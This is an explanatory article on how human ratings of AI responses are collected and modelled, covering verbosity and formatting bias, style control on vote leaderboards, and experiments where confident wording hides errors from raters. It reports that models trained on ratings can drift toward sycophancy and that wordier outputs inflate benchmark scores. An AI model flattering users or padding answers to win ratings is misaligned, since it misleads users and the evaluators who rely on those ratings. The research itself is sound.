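# What Human Raters Like and What They Judge Appropriate in AI Responses

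## How AI responses are rated and what a rating can mean

Companies that build conversational AI systems ask people to rate the responses, and use the ratings to compare and train the systems. The rater may be a paid annotator, a participant in a study, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up icon. The rating records which response the person favored, but usually not why. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may have found it more accurate or more pleasant to read, or may have taken its length as a sign of care without reading all of it.

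Raters reliably favor some features of a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists earlier findings that models built to mimic human ratings favor longer responses, that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are, and that people prefer responses that agree with them. A system that learns from such ratings may drift toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It is less clear whether the same people would stand by their ratings if asked directly which response is more correct, or how an AI should respond.

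### How raters give their answers

Most training data come from comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale used in some early work forces a choice. Developers often reduce the mark to A or B before training, so strong and weak preferences count the same. Comparisons are appealing partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

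Other raters give each response a number. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 that Chen and colleagues analyzed, up to four AI models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Lambert describes a simpler scale, from 1 to 5, on which the top grade means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and the bottom grade means "incorrect or unhelpful". A clear, friendly answer with a serious factual error fits none of the five grades well, and two careful raters could give it very different scores. Developers can turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

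A thumbs up or down is the least demanding form of rating. It applies to a single response, without comparison to another, and comes only from users who choose to click.

### From ratings to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these answers to train a language model. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect ratings and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

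Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a score $r$, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that raters prefer one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose response A has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only their difference.

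Developers fit the reward model by looking for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A in the example, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.31, and the fitting procedure makes a larger change to the scores, in B's favor.

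No term in the formula stands for accuracy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the score represents whatever the annotator based the choice on, and that using the formula does not require believing that human values are single numbers. Lambert similarly notes that the winning response in the data is often better than the alternative on screen without being correct. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that annotators work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

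RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. Human preferences influence training most where no such check exists, as with tone, format or advice on a contested question.

### Approval, judgment and truth

A researcher can ask a rater which of two responses to the same question she prefers overall, which measures her approval. The researcher can also ask which response is more correct, or closer to how an AI ought to respond, which measures her judgment. Checking the facts against a reliable reference measures verified correctness, which does not depend on what the rater thinks.

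The approval–judgment gap is how far a rater's approval of responses differs from her judgment of the same responses. A rater who says "B is more accurate, but I would rather read A" shows this gap, though she may not have made a mistake. The judgment–truth gap is how far raters' judgments of correctness differ from verified correctness. A rater who calls A more accurate when A is wrong has made a mistake, even if her approval matches her judgment.

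Judging whether a response is correct also differs from judging whether it is appropriate. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether her father would have survived his stroke if she had called an ambulance an hour earlier, and according to the medical evidence he very probably would have. The response "Almost certainly. You waited, and it killed him" is accurate but cruel, so a rater can consistently mark it as both correct and inappropriate. Another response could give the same odds, add that many people fail to recognize the early signs, and be just as correct. A response can also be appropriate but incorrect, such as a courteous, well-organized answer that includes all the suitable warnings but gives the wrong dose of a drug. The judgment–truth gap applies only to correctness, because there is no set of right answers for checking ratings of appropriateness, and people dispute whose judgment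 should decide what is appropriate.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rater sees 100 pairs, each with one long and one short response. For every pair she says which response she likes more and, separately, which she judges better.

| | Judges long better | Judges short better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long more | 51 | 14 | 65 |
| Likes short more | 4 | 31 | 35 |
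| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The rater likes the longer response more in 65 pairs and judges it more appropriate in 55, a net gap of 10 percentage points. Her two answers differ more often than that, in 18 pairs. In 14 of them she likes the longer response more but judges the shorter one more appropriate, and in the other 4 she does the opposite, which offsets part of the gap. If the split had been nine and nine, the net gap would have been zero, but her answers would still have differed in 18 pairs.

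People also change their answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose the researcher repeats one of the questions and 12 of the 100 answers flip. Given this retest baseline, most of the 18 reversals may be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the net gap, because repetition alone should move about as many answers toward longer responses as away from them, roughly six each way, and here the reversals run 14 to 4. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split at least that lopsided only about 3 percent of the time.

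A ten-point gap like the one in the table would matter in training. If length were the only feature available to a reward model, fitting the model to the approvals would give long responses a score advantage of $\ln(65/35)$, or about 0.62. Fitting it to the judgments would give them an advantage of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20, which is roughly a third as large.

Now suppose experts check all 100 pairs and find the long response better in 48. The rater's judgment then favors length by 7 points more than the experts' verdicts do. Someone who had only her approvals and the experts' verdicts would see a 17-point difference and could not tell how much of it she would disown if asked.

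### Different criteria

Results like those in this table have at least three possible explanations. The least worrying is that raters use different criteria for the two questions. Their overall preference can reflect tone, ease of reading and the pleasure of feeling understood, which they are supposed to set aside when judging correctness.

The form of a question can change how much weight people give to each feature of the options. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments with pairs of bets, including one experiment run in a Las Vegas casino. One bet in a typical pair offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87 percent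 of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. The favored explanation is that people focus more on the amount to be won when naming a price, because a price is also an amount of money, and give more weight to the odds when choosing.

Slovic concludes that people often have no existing ranking of complex or unfamiliar options, so they construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Such preferences can be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people made a decision were back at their starting point a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If liking an AI response works the same way, a rater's approval may be sincere when she gives it but a poor guide to what she will want later that day.

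Some apparent reversals are errors, though. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, had people answer choice questions on three occasions and state prices on two more. They attributed a considerable fraction of the reversals to errors in pricing, while errors in choosing played a minor role. Slovic himself reports that reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a user who compares two chatbot answers faces no such penalty.

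Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this literature to RLHF and report that annotators in existing datasets often contradict themselves. In their view, when one response is clearly better, a rater's choice probably reflects a stable preference, and a rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. They are more concerned about value-laden or ambiguous cases, and about "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no opinion. They also point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so raters may disagree about a response only because they interpreted the question differently.

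### Skipped checks

Checking facts takes work, and raters can choose a favorite response without doing it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people score responses for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in the same responses. Refusals lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and departures from the information in the prompt had much less effect. The people marking errors also agreed far more closely about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which is consistent with refusals being easier to spot.

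How a skipped check affects the two gaps depends on when the rater skips it. If she looks something up only when asked about correctness, her judgment moves closer to the truth and further from her approval. If she skips the check both times, her judgment is a guess and may well repeat her approval. More time, better pay or a reference text beside the response ought to help in either case, but none of these should change the preference of a rater who knew the facts all along and liked the less accurate response better.

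### Style that changes belief

The third possibility is harder to detect. A response's assertiveness (how confidently it is worded, regardless of accuracy) may lead a rater to believe what it says. She then likes the response and sincerely judges it more correct. Her approval and judgment agree even though both are wrong, so a small approval–judgment gap is weak evidence that ratings are sound.

The halo effect, the spread of an overall impression into ratings of specific qualities, makes this plausible. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, credit the name to Thorndike, who wrote about it in 1920, and complain that most later evidence was correlational, since likable people might really be better looking on average. So they filmed the same Belgian college instructor in two interviews, warm and respectful of students in one, cold and distrustful in the other, and showed each of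 118 students one version. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and French accent split the same way. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference had come from what he said.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said no, although it had. Those who had seen the cold version believed the influence ran the other way, and that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. A rater's assurance that she ignored a response's tone and considered only its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that she did.

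The experiment applies only partly to ratings of factual accuracy, because accuracy isn't a matter of taste the way an accent is. Nisbett and Wilson describe a closer parallel, in which Landy and Sigall gave male students an essay to grade along with information about its supposed author. The students rated the essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. They had the whole text and could have judged it on its merits.

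Hosking and colleagues saw something similar with AI responses. As an attention check, they included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Being off topic doesn't make a response's facts less true, and raters were instructed to assess factual accuracy in absolute terms. They still marked these responses as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that an early impression of poor quality influenced the ratings of each separate error.

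### What a clean test needs

To measure an approval–judgment gap, researchers must ask the same raters both questions about the same responses. Hosking and colleagues had separate groups rate overall quality and errors, so their design can show which errors lower the average score, but not whether any one person would have liked a response and judged it worse. The questions must also be separate and plainly worded, because a single scale from "incorrect or unhelpful" to "correct, clear, and notably helpful" combines the two answers.

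Researchers should randomize the order of the questions. If every rater says which response they like before judging which is more correct, the first answer may influence the second, either because liking a response makes it seem more correct (a halo effect) or because raters want to seem consistent. Half the raters should judge correctness first. Researchers should also vary which response appears first.

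The next step is a retest baseline, in which the same raters answer the same question again about the same responses. The interval should match the one between the liking question and the judgment question, because a preference that fades in 15 minutes will look steadier over two minutes than over a week. Both questions need repeating because answers to one may be noisier than answers to the other, just as Schmidt and Hey found prices noisier than choices. Measuring the gap between judgment and truth also requires verified answers.

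Retesting raters shows only whether their answers are consistent. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot reveal how she reads the word. Researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or compare how different groups use the same word.

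## What large collections of preference votes reward

Much of the evidence about which AI responses people prefer comes from raters who were asked only which response was better. Developers, universities and ranking websites have collected hundreds of thousands of these votes. Researchers can rarely use them to compare what a rater liked with what she judged appropriate, but they can look for what the winning responses have in common. Length was one of the first features they noticed.

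### Length in early preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined datasets that developers were using for RLHF. In WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between long answers to open questions, the longer answer won 55.7 percent of the time. Among technical answers from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decided the winner, the longer one won 59.6 percent of the time.

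Training a reward model on the WebGPT votes enlarged their tilt of less than six points toward longer answers. The model predicted 61.5 percent of raters' choices, and its scores correlated strongly with length (0.72). Singhal and colleagues found that the model had trouble learning from most pairs, and that the pairs it learned with confidence were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

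They then trained a language model against the unbalanced reward model, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2 percent of the gain remained. That figure is unreliable because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, but in a version of the training that kept answers shorter, the share was still only 15 percent.

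Next they dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length. AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the results to the original model's answers in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. Training for length had apparently changed the content as well as the length. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text, yet it won only 48 percent of comparisons.

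The same preference appears in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between two replies in a conversation. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) plotted the choices against the difference in word count and found that people tended to favor the longer reply, and that GPT-4 favored it more strongly. GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters when they had chosen the longer reply, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one.

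Length may partly stand in for other qualities that raters prefer. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a search for features that predict the winners in HH-RLHF. The two with the largest positive weights were "includes educational content" and "is structured with clear, distinct sections", both of which add words. In SHP, which is built from Reddit users' votes on human-written answers, "is longer and more detailed" was itself among the strongest predictors.

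### Which traits win in newer collections

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared three more recent collections on 40 traits. The first, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two expert and two non-expert annotators. The second is a sample of 10,000 votes from mid-2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The third is PRISM, whose conversations focus on controversial and value-laden topics.

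For every pair, an AI annotator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) marked which response showed more of a trait, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared those marks with the human votes, using a measure they call strength:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = 2a - 1$$

Here $a$ is the share of votes for the response with more of the trait, among pairs where the two responses differed on it. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, rescales that share so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the responses differed on the trait. In MultiPref, one response was more verbose than the other in 96 percent of pairs, and raters chose the more verbose one about 68 percent of the time. Verbosity therefore has a kappa of 0.35 and a strength of 0.34, the highest strength of any trait in the dataset.

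| The response ... | MultiPref | Arena votes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| is more factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| agrees more with the user | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Verbosity was less important on the arena, where the wordier answer won about 58 percent of the time and formatting was slightly more important than verbosity. Politeness made almost no difference there, though it mattered in the other two collections.

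The figures for factual correctness are low because the annotator saw a difference in correctness in only 14 percent of MultiPref pairs, and low relevance pulls strength down. In those pairs, raters chose the more correct response about three times in four, which is more often than they chose the wordier response when the two differed in verbosity. Nearly every pair differs in length and far fewer differ noticeably in accuracy, so the table doesn't show that raters prefer length to accuracy.

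The annotator's labels are themselves doubtful, especially on factual correctness. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs by hand. Where they and the annotator both saw a difference, they agreed with it about verbosity 95 percent of the time but about factual correctness only 64 percent of the time. Random mistakes about correctness would make it look less important to raters than it is. Systematic mistakes could make it look more important. The annotator tended to label the same responses more correct, longer, better structured and more confident, so it may have been subject to a halo effect of its own.

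Experts also preferred longer responses, but less strongly than non-experts did. In MultiPref, the strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also have needed less explanation, in which case their votes reflected a different taste rather than fewer mistakes.

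One trait, agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong, comes close to a definition of sycophancy. Responses differed on this trait in only 5 percent of the arena pairs, but within those pairs about 64 percent of votes went to the more agreeable response. In MultiPref, the more agreeable response got about 32 percent of votes. Arena users voted on replies to their own prompts, while MultiPref annotators voted on replies to other people's. This may not explain the contrast, because PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts and split almost evenly.

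### Style control

If length and formatting win votes, developers can climb a vote-based ranking by making answers longer and more heavily formatted. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena was wordier than the public release in nearly every pair that Findeis and colleagues compared. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, already used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into one strength score for each model. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an adjustment called style control, which adds a term to that formula.

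The procedure starts with a measure of how much the two answers in each vote differ in length. LMSYS divides the difference by the total, so that 500 tokens against 520 counts as a small difference (20/1,020, or 0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (20/60, or 0.33). It then rescales the result to a standard unit, $z$. Counts of headers, lists and bold text get the same treatment. With length alone, the formula becomes

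$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models and $\gamma$ is the number of points that one unit of extra length is worth. LMSYS fits $\gamma$ to the votes along with the strengths, so length competes with the models for credit. It then sets the length term to zero and ranks the models on $\beta$ alone, as if every pair of answers had been equally long.

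With all four style features included, the length coefficient was 0.249. If two models are equally strong and one gives an answer one unit longer, the longer answer gets $1/(1+e^{-0.25})$, or about 56 percent, of the votes. If the model with the shorter answer is slightly stronger, by 0.20, it still gets only 49 percent, because the length effect is larger than its advantage in strength. With the length term set to zero, it gets 55 percent.

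The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length. In the same way, the length coefficient can include the effect of any quality that tends to accompany length but has no term of its own in the formula.

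Controlling for both length and formatting changed some models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Neighboring models were close enough in strength for style to reorder them, but style didn't account for the top model's lead.

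Style control has since become a common part of vote-based rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the method to control for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a response. The website, now called Arena, still maintains style-controlled text rankings, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* runs to late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that also uses style control.

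### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval applies a similar correction to an AI judge. In the original benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's average chance of being preferred. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score was easy to inflate. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 22.9 percent when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked to give as much detail as possible.

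Their correction predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length. The length term flattens out, so going from very long to extremely long adds little. They fit the formula to the judge's preferences, set the length term to zero and recalculate the score. The baseline's range then shrank to 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

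Length control also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance. The improvement is a little surprising because the human votes behind the arena ranking also favored length. The most likely explanation is that the AI judge had favored length more than people did, as GPT-4 did in Saito and colleagues' comparison. A closer match with human votes therefore provides little evidence about whether length misleads people.

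Length control left some room for manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the length requested. AlpacaEval's judge and baseline also date from 2023, and current models are far stronger than either, so the benchmark is now more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to the best systems.

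### Raters who want different lengths

An average preference for longer answers can hide a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of responses that several people had judged, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters favored different responses in about 39 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

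One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. It's hard to call a preference for either response a mistake. Where people differ like this, a single length coefficient describes a majority and may suit neither those who prefer longer responses nor those who prefer shorter ones.

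Reward models tend not to reflect such splits. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. For MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on majority votes still gave its preferred response an average 66 percent chance of winning.

More recent votes raise doubts about whether people still prefer longer responses. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a study in which people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then choose between them. The data run through June 2026 and include about 50,000 decisive votes on 51 models. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, estimated how much each feature of a conversation changed the odds of winning, holding the strength of the models constant. One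 unit of extra verbosity multiplied the odds by 0.96, which gives the wordier model about 49 percent of the votes. The 2024 arena coefficient is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.28.

The two figures come from different people, models and kinds of conversation, and Prolific used AI judges to score the features. Models may also have become so long-winded that more words no longer help. Participants' comments fit that explanation, since they praised the most detailed models for being thorough but complained about the same models' "walls of text".

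When Prolific pooled all the votes, more sycophantic responses had 1.33 times the odds of winning. Much of that came from differences between models. With model strength held constant, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, meaning the more sycophantic response won about 53 percent of the votes. Achieving the user's goal had a larger effect, at 1.28. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger preference for sycophancy unless its developers corrected for it.

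Together, these features predicted only about 66 percent of people's choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Prolific also tried an AI judge that read both conversations, which raised accuracy by about a percentage point. Features that an AI model proposed after seeing choices with explanations made predictions slightly worse, and information about the individual rater barely helped. Most of the errors came from close contests. Length, flattery and confidence may decide some of these, but none of the measures Prolific tried explained the rest.

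Participants rated the models overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and a single factor explained 65 percent of the variation in the five ratings. Prolific reads this as a halo effect and doubts that the match with the 66 percent is a coincidence. The match is weak evidence of a link because the two percentages are on different scales. A coin toss would predict half of people's choices while explaining none of the variation in their ratings.

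Some of the unexplained third could be noise, and asking raters the same questions again would help show how much. If noise explained all of it, even someone who knew each rater's usual favorite could predict only 66 percent of the choices. Raters would then change at least 34 percent of their answers on a retest, assuming their departures from their usual favorites were independent from one occasion to the next. Prolific plans a retest but hasn't run one.

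HUMAINE also comes closest to recording both what a person likes and what they judge appropriate. In about 17 percent of decisive votes, at least one of the four specific ratings went against the overall choice, as when someone picked the friendlier model although the other had accomplished more. This hints at an approval–judgment gap. But people gave all the ratings together, so their overall impression may have influenced the specific ratings (a halo effect), and "task performance" covers more than correctness. Arena users give only a preference vote, so a vote for a longer response doesn't show whether the user judged it more accurate.

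### When style control removes quality

Longer answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. Its formula has a term for length but none for useful steps, so the length coefficient reflects the effects of both.

Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.25 coefficient comes from voters who are impressed by length alone and 0.15 from content they have good reason to want. One model writes answers a unit longer than an otherwise equal rival's because it explains its reasoning, and it wins 56 percent of the raw votes. Removing only the effect of length alone would leave it with 54 percent, but style control removes the full 0.25 and rates the two models equal. A second model that writes equally long answers by repeating itself loses the same 0.25, which is the intended correction for padding. Style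 control removes real quality whenever extra length brings content that voters value and no other term in the formula captures it.

Correcting for length can also cause the opposite error, overrating short answers. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set won 3.7 percent of comparisons. A simple version of length control raised that to 25.9 percent, because the formula attributed the losses to shortness and estimated how well the model would have done at full length. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw figure.

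Setting the length term to zero also assumes that equal length is the fair comparison. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* raises the objection that many requests have no clear right length. A study plan needs more text than the name of a capital city, and a model that adjusts its length to the request may be showing skill.

Adding terms for tone or emojis to a statistical model of the votes doesn't isolate their effect, since cheerful answers may also be better ones, as Arena acknowledges. For that reason, LMSYS named randomized trials as a next step. In such a trial, researchers could vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, so any change in the votes would come from the length.

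## Experiments that vary confidence, complexity and length

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of vote data by creating the responses themselves. They have a model answer the same question once cautiously and once confidently, or once briefly and once at length, and compare how people rate the versions. The comparison works only if the versions are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange because a model instructed to sound unsure may also leave things out. Hosking and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind and found that a confident tone affects how accurate people think a response is, as well as how much they like it.

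### Which errors lower the score

In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lower overall scores much more than factual errors do. They collected 900 responses to requests for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, according to how happy they would be to receive it. Another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error: factual mistakes, misrepresenting the prompt, self-contradiction, irrelevance, wrong formatting, repetition, refusal, poor grammar, harmful content, and acting like a person (offering to make a phone call, for example).

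The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the error marks, and removed any error type that added little to the prediction. Six of the ten types remained. The four they removed were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1 percent of responses, so their removal is only weak evidence that people don't mind them.

The weight on factual errors may be small because the people scoring quality did not mind the errors or did not notice them. The people marking errors may also have marked the wrong responses, since they agreed least about factual errors, and unreliable marks predict scores poorly.

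The raters who marked errors also gave an overall score after finishing their checks. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's did. Looking for errors apparently led them to give errors more weight, although some may just have wanted their answers to look consistent.

### Confident and cautious versions

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond authoritatively and persuasively. A third asked for short, simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth for technical language, as if from an expert. The study covered 1,500 responses, including a baseline set without style instructions. As before, one group scored quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex each response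 was.

Overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68) and less strongly with complexity (0.53), and the cautious responses scored lowest. The correlation with assertiveness is hard to interpret because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good response is usually more persuasive than a bad one.

The error marks are more informative because the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, that contain a factual error.

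| Style requested | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked assertive responses as wrong less than a third as often as cautious ones, while the researchers found assertive responses to be wrong about twice as often. The crowdworkers therefore missed more errors in assertive text. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the prompt.

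These raters were asked about facts and instructed to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google. A developer therefore can't avoid the influence of tone by asking "Is this correct?" instead of "Do you like it?", because tone affects both answers. Few raters probably looked much up, given their pay. They received £0.60 per pair of responses, and at the study's median rate of over £13 an hour, they had less than three minutes to read two responses and check each for seven types of error.

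Complex language had no comparable effect on judgments of fact. The crowd marked about as many factual errors in complex text as in simple text, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex text. Complex language seemed to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2 percent of complex responses and the crowd in 3.2 percent.

Some of the difference between the crowd and the researchers comes from how the study combined marks. Four people checked each response and the majority decided, so an error that only one of them spotted didn't count. But the rule applied to every style, so it doesn't easily explain why the crowd's shortfall was 5 points for cautious text and 22 for assertive text.

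The cautious instruction is a more serious problem because it changed what the responses said. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own figures rest on about 60 responses per style, or fewer after removing refusals, so the doubling in real errors is roughly 6 errors against 14 and could be partly chance. The contrast between 2.2 and 24.6 percent for assertive text is too large to explain that way. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which may make raters rely even more on tone or may just leave fewer errors for them to miss.

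### How people respond to hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) isolated the wording more completely in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities and showed them only the first words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then decided whether to rely on the agent's answer or look it up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 percent of the time and on hedged ones about 10 percent of the time. They also relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 percent of the time, so people treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

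Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin hedged only when it was wrong, and players made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In another, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those 73 percent of the time. Even in the rounds where Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, these players chose correctly only 86 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the third group, whose Marvin had been too hesitant early on. These figures exclude the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, whom the researchers suspected of not trying, so ordinary users might do worse.

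People can react strongly to hedges in a game about reliance without disliking hedged answers. For evidence on approval, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.5 percent of winning responses and 5.0 percent of losing ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in losing responses. Raters therefore seem to have mildly disliked hedges and had no particular preference for emphatic certainty. Some of the dislike may have been reasonable, since a model may hedge most when it has little useful to say.

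The preference was much stronger in the scores of a reward model trained on these datasets, which averaged 4.0 for plain openings, 0.8 for emphatic ones and −1.9 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening should beat a hedged one more than 99 times in 100 with that 5.9-point gap. The researchers scored openings alone rather than full responses, which may exaggerate the penalty for hedging.

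Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed the tone of a full explanation while keeping its content the same. Each of 800 participants saw an image and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or deliberately flawed, with a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers then swapped individual words at random to make its tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

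About 50 percent of participants reported an error in the hedged versions, 47 percent in the neutral ones and 41 percent in the confident ones. These shares appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for explanations with a missing step, which people already overlooked about 60 percent of the time. Tone made almost no difference to whether participants agreed with the verdict or would trust the system with similar verdicts.

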